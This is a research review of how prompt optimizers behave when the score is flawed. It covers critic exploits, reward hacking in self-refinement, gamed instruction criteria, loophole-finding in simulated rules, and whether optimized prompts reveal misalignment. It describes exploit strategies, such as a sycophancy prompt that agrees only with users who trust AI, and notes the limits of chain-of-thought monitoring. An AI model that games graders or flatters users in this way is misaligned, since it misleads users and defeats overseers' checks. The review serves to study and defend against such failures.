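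### Written comments on several criteria

An optimizer can receive comments on many qualities even when it selects prompts by one score. *CriSPO* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to summarization. A model compared generated summaries with reference summaries, chose aspects to criticize, such as length or style, and suggested changes to the prompt. The optimizer selected prompts by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference.

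Prompts written with these comments averaged 44.4 on a set of chat conversations, compared with 41.1 when the model gave only general criticism. Specifying the aspects in advance worked about as well, averaging 44.5.

To add a second metric, He and colleagues froze the optimized prompt and tuned only a suffix, which began as an instruction to be faithful to the source. They scored each suffix by its average rank on the two metrics. Across four datasets, the average faithfulness score rose from 66.0 to 70.3, while ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 44.9. Tuning the whole prompt raised faithfulness only to 66.7. About two-thirds of the suffix method's gain came from one dataset of news articles. The faithfulness scores came from AlignScore, an automatic metric that also guided the tuning, so they can't show whether the suffix exploited that metric's errors.

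Asking a model for advice on several criteria at once can make the advice generic. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, used an extended version of TextGrad to optimize a judge's prompt for rating summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the source. When one model call wrote advice for all four criteria together, another model rated the advice's focus on a single criterion at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 9.0 when each criterion had a separate call. The optimizer followed the advice closely in both cases. In six of ten configurations, no optimized prompt beat the starting instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5".

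Writing the instructions separately didn't solve the problem. Darshan and Divekar put the best instruction for each of the four criteria into one prompt, and the judge's average rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.305 to 0.220, below the 0.284 of the generic prompt. On the consistency criterion, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.105. These results come from one dataset and a small judge model, although the loss of focus also appeared with stronger models.

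These results don't necessarily conflict with CriSPO's. Its comments covered many aspects of the text but were all used to improve one score, whereas Darshan and Divekar had four scores to improve. The hypothesis team is closer to Darshan and Divekar's situation, so it might do better to request separate comments on coherence, novelty and support, and to rate each with a separate call.

### Frontiers across criteria

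GEPA's default frontier compares prompts case by case, but *Candidate Selection Strategies* describes a setting that compares them by criterion and keeps only those that are best on at least one. With coherence and novelty as the criteria, this setting would keep C and D but drop B, even though B is on the true Pareto frontier. If the team added support as a third criterion, C would lead on two criteria and D on one. GEPA would then revise C two-thirds of the time, D one-third, and E never.

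The documentation acknowledges this weakness and recommends a custom selector when there are only a few criteria. Another option is to count the best prompt on each case as well as on each criterion, which gives balanced prompts more chances to be selected.

A true Pareto frontier has the opposite problem. With support included, all five prompts are on it, because each beats every other prompt on something. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, a guide to the program-writing system AlphaEvolve, warns that with too many metrics, almost every program leads on at least one, and the search spends most of its time on trivial or noisy metrics. The guide advises using no more than three to five metrics. The number of candidates also matters. *MAGE* (2026) found that three prompts per round differed too little in accuracy for Pareto selection to be useful, while five were enough.

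A frontier only postpones the choice, because the team will deploy one prompt. In the version of GEPA that Agrawal and colleagues describe, the final choice still depends on the average score.

### Weights that adjust themselves

Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, let users set a limit for each requirement and have the optimizer adjust the weights. With a minimum support of 6, a simplified version of their score for the five prompts is

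$$J=\frac{c+n}{2}+\lambda\,(s-6).$$

The weight *λ* starts at 1, where C leads with 8.5. C exceeds the minimum by 3, so the optimizer reduces *λ* in proportion, for example by 0.3. At 0.7, E leads. E exceeds the minimum by only 1, so *λ* falls more slowly. Once *λ* drops below 0.3, B leads but misses the minimum by 4, so the optimizer raises *λ* by 0.4 and E leads again. E wins whenever *λ* is between 0.3 and 0.75, which is equivalent to the earlier weights of 0.23 to 0.43. The team no longer has to guess the weight, but it should check the final prompt against the minimum in case the search stops while B is ahead.

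The method can miss the best prompt that meets the requirement. If the minimum were 8, that prompt would be A. But C scores higher than A whenever *λ* is above 0.5, and E scores higher than A whenever *λ* is below 1, so no value of *λ* gives A the highest score. Dong and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that such gaps don't occur. Checking every saved prompt against the minimum would find A.

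In tests on tool-using agents, a version of CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of three task domains and two models. No competing method, whether it used fixed weights or Pareto selection, did so in more than one. The comparison favors CAPO somewhat, because the other methods weren't built to meet limits. Dong and colleagues note that meeting the limits on a test set doesn't guarantee meeting them in general.

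Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, studied the simpler problem of choosing from a fixed list of prompts. Their method tests prompts in rounds and drops the worst, ranking those that seem to meet the requirement above those that don't. One of the main hazards in their analysis is "deceivers", their term for prompts like B that beat the best acceptable prompt on the main metric but violate the requirement.

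In one experiment, the task was to choose among 100 summarization prompts, with word overlap as the main metric and a minimum score for brevity. A prompt that missed the brevity requirement by more than 10% counted as zero. In one setting, with an average of ten tests per prompt, the best method scored 0.147, compared with 0.044 for testing every prompt equally. The advantage was much smaller when the goal was to find the whole Pareto frontier. There, the best method reached about 90% of the achievable result, compared with the low to mid 80s for equal testing.

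Brevity is easy to add as a criterion because a program can count words or tokens exactly. *MOPrompt* (2025) likewise traded accuracy against prompt length and found a prompt that matched the best alternative's 97% accuracy and was 31% shorter. Support from evidence is harder to add because somebody has to find the evidence and judge it. If the critic gives B a 7 for support, B will pass the minimum of 6 and win, and adjusting *λ* won't help because there will be no measured violation to correct.

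## What have prompt optimizers done when the score was flawed?

An early experiment on this question used a similar feedback loop to optimize essays instead of prompts. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. A language model acting as judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the same model acting as author revised it. After five rounds, 23 human annotators, all with degrees or teaching jobs in the humanities, scored the essays on the same rubric. Three annotators scored each version, and nobody scored two versions from the same series of revisions.

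With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which stopped rising and then fell in the last round. The annotators agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they saw no improvement in depth, detail or style after the first round, and in some cases saw a decline toward the end.

The size of the gap depended on which earlier rounds each role could see. Pan and colleagues showed each role either one or three. When both roles saw the same rounds, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap wasn't statistically significant. When GPT-3.5 scored the essays without any history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric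 in the same way, but they didn't test different models in the two roles.

This kind of inflation might occur when the critic and the rewriting model share one long conversation. The hypothesis team's critic should avoid it if it rates each hypothesis in a fresh call.

GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and by the later rounds the human scores were rising too. Both models are now several generations old, and a brief search found no direct replication with newer ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) has the closest later result, but it trained a model's weights instead of optimizing a prompt. It trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on grade-school math, using the model's own judgments of its answers as the reward. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. In the other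 two runs, the acceptance rate fell slightly. So the effect isn't limited to GPT-3.5, but it doesn't appear every time.

### Prompts that add a safety margin

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, looked for signs of gaming in the optimized prompts themselves. Their optimizer, also called PrefPO, picks two prompts from a pool and runs both. A language model called the discriminator reads the two outputs, but not the prompts, and chooses the one that better meets a set of criteria written in plain language. Another model call rewrites the losing prompt using the discriminator's comments, and the new version joins the pool. The winning prompt stays in the pool unchanged.

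They tested PrefPO on IFEval, a benchmark of requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. From its 541 requests, they selected the 148 that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. PrefPO and TextGrad then spent 15 rounds rewriting each request separately, with GPT-5 supplying the criticism and GPT-4o carrying out the request. The researchers kept the first version that passed all 20 of its runs or, if none did, the version that passed most often. Finally, GPT-4.1 judged whether each prompt gamed the criteria, with three votes per prompt:

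| Prompts | Passed all 20 runs | Flagged as gaming the criteria | Average length, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 0% (by selection) | 12.8% | 1 |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 85.8% | 14.7 |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 37.2% | 4.7 |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 75.7% | 31% | 2.2 |

One request asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. Other optimized prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the original request allowed. TextGrad was flagged much more often but had no clear advantage, since the two pass rates differ by less than their margins of error.

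It's debatable whether a change like this counts as reward hacking. A response with 65 sentences satisfies a minimum of 50, and a margin of 15 is sensible if the model counts badly. But someone who wanted 50 good sentences may get 15 more of padding, and the pass rate doesn't reflect the difference. Singhal and colleagues argue that such rules make responses worse. The flags can't establish this because they classify prompts and don't measure response quality.

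The rates are also uncertain. No optimizer had touched the original requests, so the 12.8% flagged among them are probably mostly false alarms. If GPT-4.1 wrongly flags that share of all honest prompts and catches every dishonest one, the true rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. But TextGrad's prompts are three times as long as PrefPO's, and GPT-4.1 may wrongly flag longer prompts more often because they contain more rules. Its three votes usually agreed, but it could have made the same mistake each time.

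Singhal and colleagues were also comparing their own method with a rival, and no human checked the flags. Sixteen people did rate a sample of the prompts for readability and similar qualities, and they preferred PrefPO's. But all sixteen worked at Distyl AI, the company that built PrefPO, and their ratings agreed poorly with one another. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO games the criteria less because it rewrites only the losing prompt, which gives questionable changes fewer chances to build up. This is plausible, but the comparison with TextGrad can't confirm it because the two methods differ in several other ways.

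### Faults in the critic, the test program and the labels

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi's account of running prompt optimizers on contract and code review, describes more drastic failures. In three of them, the score rose or seemed about to rise, but the failures had different causes.

The keyword boilerplate described earlier exploited a fault in the critic. A model reviewed contract clauses and explained each decision, and the critic compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. Opening every explanation with keywords the critic rewarded raised the share that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's precision in finding defects reportedly didn't change.

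The account gives no figures for that precision. The pass rates before and after must also come from different sets of cases, because a single set would need at least 65 cases to produce both percentages, and none of the test suites that score explanations this way has more than 19. This makes the size of the jump hard to interpret.

Another failure came from the harness, the program that runs the tests and computes the score. The optimizer was revising the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the score was the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge wrote ordinary prose with no ratings. When the harness found no rating, it recorded a 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer chose the prompt without a rubric as the winner. A person reviewing the results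 caught the mistake.

Giving every program a 3 can produce a lower average error than actually judging the programs when most of the reference ratings are near the middle of the scale. Suppose experts give three programs 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The judge correctly identifies the best program, but its average error is 1.33. Rating all three programs 3 cuts the error to 0.67 but doesn't show which program is better.

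The placeholder looks like an abbreviation that the rewriting model used instead of copying out the rubric, and nothing suggests that the optimizer was searching for a weakness in the harness. The selection step then kept this copying error as an apparent improvement. An optimizer can exploit a flaw in a score without modeling it, because it only has to happen to produce a version that benefits from the flaw and keep it.

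Harness faults can also make good prompts look bad. In the same project, a revised prompt asked for a list of findings instead of a single object. The model's answers were still correct, but the scoring script crashed on the new format. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar case on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions. An optimizer added a clause about answer format, and the model then gave a correct answer in a form that the metric marked wrong, probably because of the clause. The model had already scored 97.4% with the initial prompt and a few examples, so there was little to gain from changing a format that worked.

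The last of the three cases came from a wrong label. Human reviewers had recorded whether contract clauses broke the rules, and a program converted their records into labels. If a certain piece of text was missing from a record, the program labeled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. The program wrongly labeled one agreement acceptable although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The model correctly reported that the clauses were missing, but the judge counted this as a false alarm. In response, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

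In that case the judge correctly compared the model's answer with the label it was given, so a better judge would have produced the same result. Replacing the critic could have prevented the keyword boilerplate, but not the damage from the parser or the label.

All of this is one person's account of private systems that nobody else can inspect. Most of the ten test suites have fewer than 20 cases, every model came from one family, and the pass rates come from single runs. Wahi also uses the failures to argue for safeguards he designed. His examples are detailed enough to be useful warnings, but he noted them while doing other work, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

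### Requirements that the score left out

Pan and colleagues describe a concurrent study, led by another researcher named Pan, that repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging, using simulated humans in place of readers. The tweets also became more toxic. The revisions targeted engagement without accounting for toxicity, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommendation system.

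In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) looked for the same effect in optimized prompts, and fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the main runs. They used GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad to optimize a prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompt told the model to return only a JSON object, cite its sources, decline if the supplied text didn't contain the answer, and use no more than 20 words. The optimizers' score counted only whether the answer exactly matched the reference answer.

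On HotpotQA, the prompts seemed to make compliance with the rules much worse. The share of correct answers on new questions rose by 21 to 34 percentage points, but violations of the citation rule rose by 11 to 42 points, and the rules on length and declining to answer were also broken more often. Han and Kim then noticed that all these violations rose and fell together, which suggested a common cause.

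The optimized prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and the experiment cut off every response at 200 tokens. When the reasoning used up the limit, the response ended before it reached an answer. A response with no answer has no citations either, and it can't decline the question, so the scoring rules counted it as violating every requirement that applied. Of 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from responses like this. Han and Kim ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

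| HotpotQA result | Token limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Correct answers | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Responses with no readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Responses with no readable answer | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
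| Unanswerable questions declined | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

When responses had enough room to finish, the optimized prompts cited sources slightly better than the starting prompt and did about as well at declining and keeping answers short. Most of the apparent drop across several requirements came from a single problem with response length.

A company with a tight token limit would still have a system that often fails to decline questions it can't answer, and the score would not reflect this, because every question used in the optimization had an answer. Even with the higher limit, between 26% and 62% of the optimized responses began with reasoning that the prompt forbade, compared with 3% before optimization. The scoring program skipped this text to find the answer, but stricter software would reject the whole response. In 61 of 63 checks, the optimized prompt still contained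 the key phrase of the instruction.

Some of the rise in accuracy probably comes from answers that match the reference wording more closely, not from better reasoning. Exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer with extra words, and the starting prompt allowed up to 20 words. The written reasoning may well have helped on HotpotQA, where a question often requires facts from several paragraphs, but Han and Kim didn't test its effect separately.

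On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions, no responses were cut short, and accuracy roughly doubled. The optimized prompts also made the model slightly better at declining unanswerable questions, even though nobody scored this. So an unscored requirement can improve along with the score if the same change helps both.

These results don't contradict Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, since each search tried at most ten different prompts and probably stopped well short of the best possible score. The study also used only one task model and had too few runs to detect small losses. It does show that a team can misread the side effects of optimization if it counts violations without looking for their cause.

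### Prompt search and weight training

A prompt optimizer can find loopholes even though it doesn't change the model's weights. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of search in 72 simulated systems of rules. Of these, 32 use real regulations without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. The other 40 contain planted loopholes, half of them in realistic settings and half in invented worlds.

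In each system, a model read the rules and the scoring scheme and proposed strategies, with no instruction to look for loopholes. A second model simulated the outcome and scored it. Whenever a strategy succeeded by exploiting a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, so the first model had to find a different strategy. In one system, which awarded points for reaching a destination cheaply, the model trained by reinforcement learning recommended "hidden city" tickets, where a traveler buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover.

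The table shows the percentage of known loopholes each method found with the same number of attempts. In this comparison, best-of-n made all its attempts at once, with no feedback. Repeated prompting was given the growing list of banned strategies. EvoPrompt is an evolutionary search that uses a language model to combine and alter candidate prompts.

| Method | Real rules | Planted, realistic | Planted, invented worlds |
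|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that updating the weights works better than searching without updates. This holds on the real rules, where reinforcement learning found the most loopholes and 91% of its strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 79% for EvoPrompt. But EvoPrompt did as well as reinforcement learning or better on the planted loopholes, and simple best-of-n did too in the invented worlds.

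A likely reason is that some planted loopholes were already common among the model's first ideas, like proxy B's exploit in Wahi's five-output model. The real rules had several interacting loopholes, and a method had to keep adapting after the obvious ones were closed.

Some of EvoPrompt's discoveries may not be usable. A language-model judge rated the feasibility of its strategies on the real rules at 1.9 out of 4, compared with 2.8 for reinforcement learning, although the difference was only 0.1 to 0.2 on the planted sets. Reinforcement learning may also have more potential than the table shows. The best version of a model trained on the real rules found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than a model trained directly on the planted sets.

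The whole comparison is simulated, and models decide both the outcomes and which loopholes count as found. Their decisions about loopholes agreed with human verdicts on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that prompt search can exploit flawed rules, but they don't show which method would be riskier with a rubric like the hypothesis team's.

### When independent quality rose

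Optimizing against a model's judgment has sometimes produced real improvements. Singhal and colleagues also ran PrefPO on nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In one version, the discriminator compared outputs without the correct answers, using only a brief description of what to look for. On separate questions with known answers, GPT-4o averaged 83.9% accuracy with the resulting prompts, compared with 71.3% with a plain prompt and 87.5% with prompts optimized when the discriminator had the correct answers.

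This is encouraging for a team without labels, but the setup had advantages that the hypothesis team lacks. The discriminator was GPT-5, a stronger model than the one it was judging, and it could often work out the correct answer. It did less well when it couldn't, as on a task about ambiguous pronouns. GPT-5 alone scored 72.0% on that task, and the version without answers reached 67.7%, compared with 81.8% for the version with answers. Giving the discriminator more examples without answers didn't help.

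Labels probably also affected the final choice of prompt, because PrefPO picks the one that does best on a validation set when one exists, and these tasks had validation sets. That would have protected the final choice from misleading comments. Some of the gain may also have come from the starting pool, since one of its two prompts already included an instruction to think step by step.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also reports a successful run. On a suite of 100 contract-editing cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points on the 19 held out. This is the only result in the account that Wahi would defend as evidence of a general improvement. But the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged prompt could change the result by one case. The same kind of judge also scored both groups, so part of the gain could still come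 from exploiting the judge's flaws.

A real improvement may also be limited to one task. According to *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a prompt that does better on one benchmark often loses its advantage on another. The paper analyzes edits from several optimizers and finds that the same kind of edit tends to help on some types of task and not on others. The analysis is observational, not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the prompts could explain part of the pattern. But if the finding is right, an optimized prompt can do poorly on new tasks without having exploited its critic. The hypothesis team's prompt, for example, could succeed on medicine questions and fail on economics questions even if every rating had been accurate.

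## Can a reader find the exploit in the optimized prompt?

Some of the faults behind these failures were visible in the prompts. Anyone who read the contract reviewer's new prompt could have seen that it asked for keyword boilerplate, and someone did notice that the code judge had lost its rubric. Reinforcement learning leaves no such text to check, and nobody can reliably read a strategy from a model's weights.

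Any strategy that a prompt optimizer finds has to go into the prompt, so a reader might be able to find an exploit there and delete it before the prompt is used. Biddulph and Carroll tested this idea in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, which Biddulph announced in February 2026 and revised in June.

Reading the optimized prompt was intended as an alternative to monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Some models don't write any, and a model can make a quick decision, such as whether to agree with a user, without writing down why. The reasoning also covers only one case at a time, so a strategy for rare cases won't appear in it until such a case occurs. And finding an exploit in the reasoning doesn't give developers a way to remove it from the weights.

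### Three flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll used three tasks with deliberately flawed reward functions. For each task, they used GEPA to optimize a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They also trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning.

Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. Half of the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a fake script that appears to grade the response. The model is rewarded for following the hint when there is one and for answering correctly otherwise, so it could earn the full reward with half of its answers wrong.

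In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas, and the model sees notes from each user's past conversations. Some users have followed AI advice without question, while others have been skeptical. The reward favors agreeing only with the trusting users.

In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases, for example ROCK to ROLL to DICE, and then criticizes its own chain. A second model reads that criticism while grading the chain. Admitting that a link is weak can lower the grade, so the model can score higher by confidently claiming that every link is valid. The hypothesis team's critic could have the same weakness if the model praises its own hypothesis in the text that the critic rates.

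### Prompts compared with reasoning

When a model rarely hacks, there is little to disclose, so Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA and reinforcement learning across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether GEPA's optimized prompt described the exploit and whether the chain of thought of the model trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it.

In all three settings, a clear majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking also described the hacking. Models that hacked about as often after reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently. In the sycophancy setting, their reasoning only sometimes expressed disbelief in the user's idea and very rarely gave the user's trust in AI as a reason for agreeing.

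The announcement gives no rates or sample sizes, so the size of the difference is unclear. The researchers chose settings in which a model can hack without reasoning about it, which puts chain-of-thought monitoring at a disadvantage. They note that exploits in coding tasks usually require planning, so they tend to appear in the reasoning. A brief search found no independent replication.

A "majority" also leaves some prompts that caused frequent hacking without describing it. Those are the prompts that a reader most needs to catch.

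### A bias that looks like advice on style

One optimized prompt from the sycophancy setting presents the task as imitating an "Expert" who writes bold, authoritative commentary. The model should first search the user's history. If the user consults doctors or lawyers, checks facts or follows regulations, the model should treat the user's suspicion as a delusion or a reaction to stress. If the user acts on advice without review, the model should confirm the suspicion and cite hidden knowledge or advanced technology.

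The prompt includes a sample reply for each type of user. The skeptic is told that there is no evidence of tracking devices in the tiles and advised to see a mental health professional. The believer is told that industrial surveillance is real and that signal-blocking pouches would help.

A careful reader would object to this at once, but much of the prompt concerns presentation: no section headers, bold type at the start of most paragraphs, and a set order for the greeting, verdict and advice. The prompt also specifies a serious, professional tone with terms like "Quantum" and "RFID".

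Biddulph and Carroll report that telling the model to use such jargon, as that last instruction does, tends to make it support users' beliefs with pseudoscience, even after the main description of the exploit is gone. A reader could miss this because the instruction looks like a preference about vocabulary.

The hypothesis team could easily overlook a similar line, "Write as an expert would, using the field's own terms and pointing out what earlier work has missed," because it sounds like sensible advice. The line asks for specialist vocabulary and the phrasing of a research gap, both of which model judges may overrate.

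### Removing the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll then tried to separate the exploit from the useful advice, a process they call prompt sanitization. They first used GEPA to optimize the prompt against the flawed reward. Next, a language model deleted the passages that described reward hacking. Finally, they ran the task with the edited prompt and measured the proxy reward, the true reward (what they actually wanted) and the hacking rate.

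In general, the proxy reward and the hacking rate fell while the true reward rose. This suggests that the optimized prompts also contained useful advice, which still worked without the exploits. But this measurement requires knowing the true reward. Biddulph and Carroll knew it because they had designed the flaws, whereas the hypothesis team would need experts to judge the output.

As an illustration, the sycophancy prompt was shortened by removing instructions that didn't contribute to the reward, and then sanitized, although the experiments didn't combine these steps. Only two instructions remain. One is to say that there is no scientific evidence and to cite psychology, stress and fatigue. The other is to give professional-sounding recommendations, such as therapy. These instructions suit the simulated users, whose ideas are false or speculative, but they would produce bad advice for someone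 whose employer really was monitoring her phone. Sanitization removes the exploit, but it doesn't make the remaining instructions suitable for cases the optimizer never saw.

Some sanitized prompts still caused hacking, though less than before. Biddulph and Carroll found that, besides the line about jargon, examples of the exploit could teach it without any explanation. In the multiple-choice setting, a prompt describing the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script made the model copy the answer from a fake script more often.

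*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a similar deletion on models whose weights had changed. Researchers trained two small Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles, with an added instruction that pointed to a loophole in the test program. The models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. So deleting a passage can be very effective when the behavior depends on it. But the models had still learned the exploit, and similar wording from a user might bring it back. Someone who read only the cleaned prompt would not see that risk.

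Deleting text also can't restore what an optimizer has removed. The optimizer in Wahi's account dropped the tax rules from the contract prompt and left no objectionable text in it, so a reader could find the loss only by comparing the new prompt with the old one.

### Exploits the prompt doesn't mention

An optimized prompt doesn't need to mention an exploit that the model already uses. Biddulph and Carroll saw this in an early version of Word Chain. The model was told to judge each phrase with "a ruthlessly critical eye", but even before optimization it often wrote no criticism, which protected the grade. The researchers fixed the task by asking the model for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.

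The same could happen to the hypothesis team. If its model uses too much specialist vocabulary by default, that vocabulary can keep earning undeserved points even though the prompt never mentions it.

The optimizer may also miss an exploit that another method would find. In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by showing GEPA examples of a reinforcement-learning model's outputs. The examples helped even when they left out the model's chain of thought, so this may be a way to put some of a trained model's strategy into words.

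They also propose using GEPA to inspect a reward before anyone trains a model on it. A prompt from Hinted MMLU could show developers that they need to remove accidental hints from their data, and one from Word Chain could show that the grader shouldn't see the model's commentary. The method can also reveal legitimate parts of a reward. The sycophancy prompts often recommended sending skeptical users to mental health professionals, and the reward did include a criterion for suggesting that these users talk to a human. The hypothesis team could read its first optimized prompt as a description of what its critic rewards. Even if the prompt contains no exploit, the critic may still have one that GEPA missed.

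Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show how much depends on the search method. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. Training a second model on such numbers can pass on the preference, although the numbers never mention an animal. Hu and colleagues instead looked for a system prompt that made the numbers as predictable as possible. If *s*\* is the original prompt, the expected loss of a candidate *s* is

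$$L(s)=H+\mathbb{E}_{x}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^{*})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big),$$

where *x* is a request to continue a sequence, *p* gives the probabilities of the model's replies, and *H* doesn't depend on *s*. The KL divergence is zero when *s* is the original prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. A perfect search with unlimited data would therefore recover the original.

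With GPT-5.4-mini writing the candidates, OPRO produced readable prompts, such as an instruction to be a strict solver of number puzzles, but none of the 20 named the animal. On average, they predicted the numbers worse than an empty prompt did, which suggests that OPRO never found the preference.

Hu and colleagues' own method, SALVE, identified the animal in 18 of 20 cases. It first trains a soft prompt, a set of vectors that replaces ordinary words. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt and keeps the sentences that best predict the numbers. The preference had started as a written instruction, so a readable description had to exist. A strategy learned through reinforcement learning might be much harder to put into words.

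### Unreadable and very long prompts

Some optimizers produce unreadable text. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace, produced gibberish in Hu and colleagues' tests. *Intriguing properties of language models* describes "evil twins", nonsensical prompts that produce the same behavior as ordinary ones. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) report that searches for the prompt that makes a given answer most predictable consistently end in unintelligible strings. They think this happens because the search problem is ill-posed, and they propose a Bayesian method that produces readable prompts.

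GEPA, OPRO and TextGrad are less likely to produce unreadable prompts because a language model writes each revision. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA. However, one way they suggest improving its results is to train the revising model by reinforcement learning. If that training rewarded only the score, and not clarity, the revisions might become harder to read.

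Length is a more ordinary obstacle, as with TextGrad's prompts in the PrefPO experiment. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) found that prompts kept growing after performance leveled off. On HotpotQA, the largest gain came early, and later additions made little difference. These extra instructions give a reader more to check and may hide the few that matter.

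*ESPO* (2026) limited GEPA's prompts to 1.2 times the length of the starting prompt. This cut their average length from 1,878 characters to 1,171 but didn't improve accuracy. The researchers say GEPA had no good way of separating essential rules from redundant ones. Even without the limit, the prompts averaged only about 300 words, which a person can read in a couple of minutes.

A reader can learn a lot from prompts of moderate length. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) examines successive GEPA prompts for science and mathematics and finds that general instructions gave way to specific methods, such as using Eisenstein's criterion in algebra. The final prompt was about twice as long as the first. An expert could judge whether such a method is sound, but not how much it contributed to the score.

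The reason for each instruction can also be unclear. Liu, Xia and colleagues argue in *Reflection in the Dark* that GEPA's path from one prompt to the next is hard to interpret. When they started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their alternative, VISTA, labels the hypotheses behind its revisions and separates them from the rewriting. *Promptimizer* (2025), a system for personal content filters, groups a prompt's mistakes by apparent cause. Its optimizer can only add or edit one rubric item at a time, and the user reviews each change. Both designs make changes easier to follow, but a model's explanation for a change can still be wrong.

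### Reading a prompt and testing it

Even a clear instruction may not reveal why the score rose. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's exact-match score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The optimized prompt includes an instruction to give only the final answer in a box, and responses became shorter and about 30% faster. But the instruction doesn't show whether the model solved more problems or only gave its answers in a form the scorer could match. To find out, someone would have to check the answers that the scorer marked wrong before the prompt was optimized.

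A prompt can also contain the right rules without the model following them, as in Han and Kim's experiment. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of language models that score transcripts, found that changing the prompt usually had a small effect but occasionally introduced large errors. A change could do very well on a few cases while making others worse without anyone noticing.

The hypothesis team could test a suspicious instruction by deleting it, generating new hypotheses for the same questions, and asking both the critic and human experts to rate the two versions:

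| Critic's rating after deletion | Experts' rating after deletion | Likely role of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | A real improvement |
| Falls | Stays the same or rises | An exploit |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Redundant |
| Stays the same or rises | Falls | A benefit that the critic misses |

The experts shouldn't know which version they are rating. Two instructions can each produce the same exploit, so deleting only one may change nothing. The team should delete related instructions together as well as separately. It can't test every combination, because a prompt with 12 instructions has 4,096 of them.

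The expert ratings are the expensive part. If the ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of two points, a test needs about 250 hypotheses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in average rating at the 5% significance level. The team could afford few tests of that size, so it would need to read the prompt first to decide which instructions to test.

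## Does a better critic solve the problem?

Deleting an exploit from a prompt doesn't change the critic, which will reward the same exploit if the optimizer finds it again. Most repairs to the critic remove some errors, but the optimizer will then favor prompts that benefit from the errors that remain.

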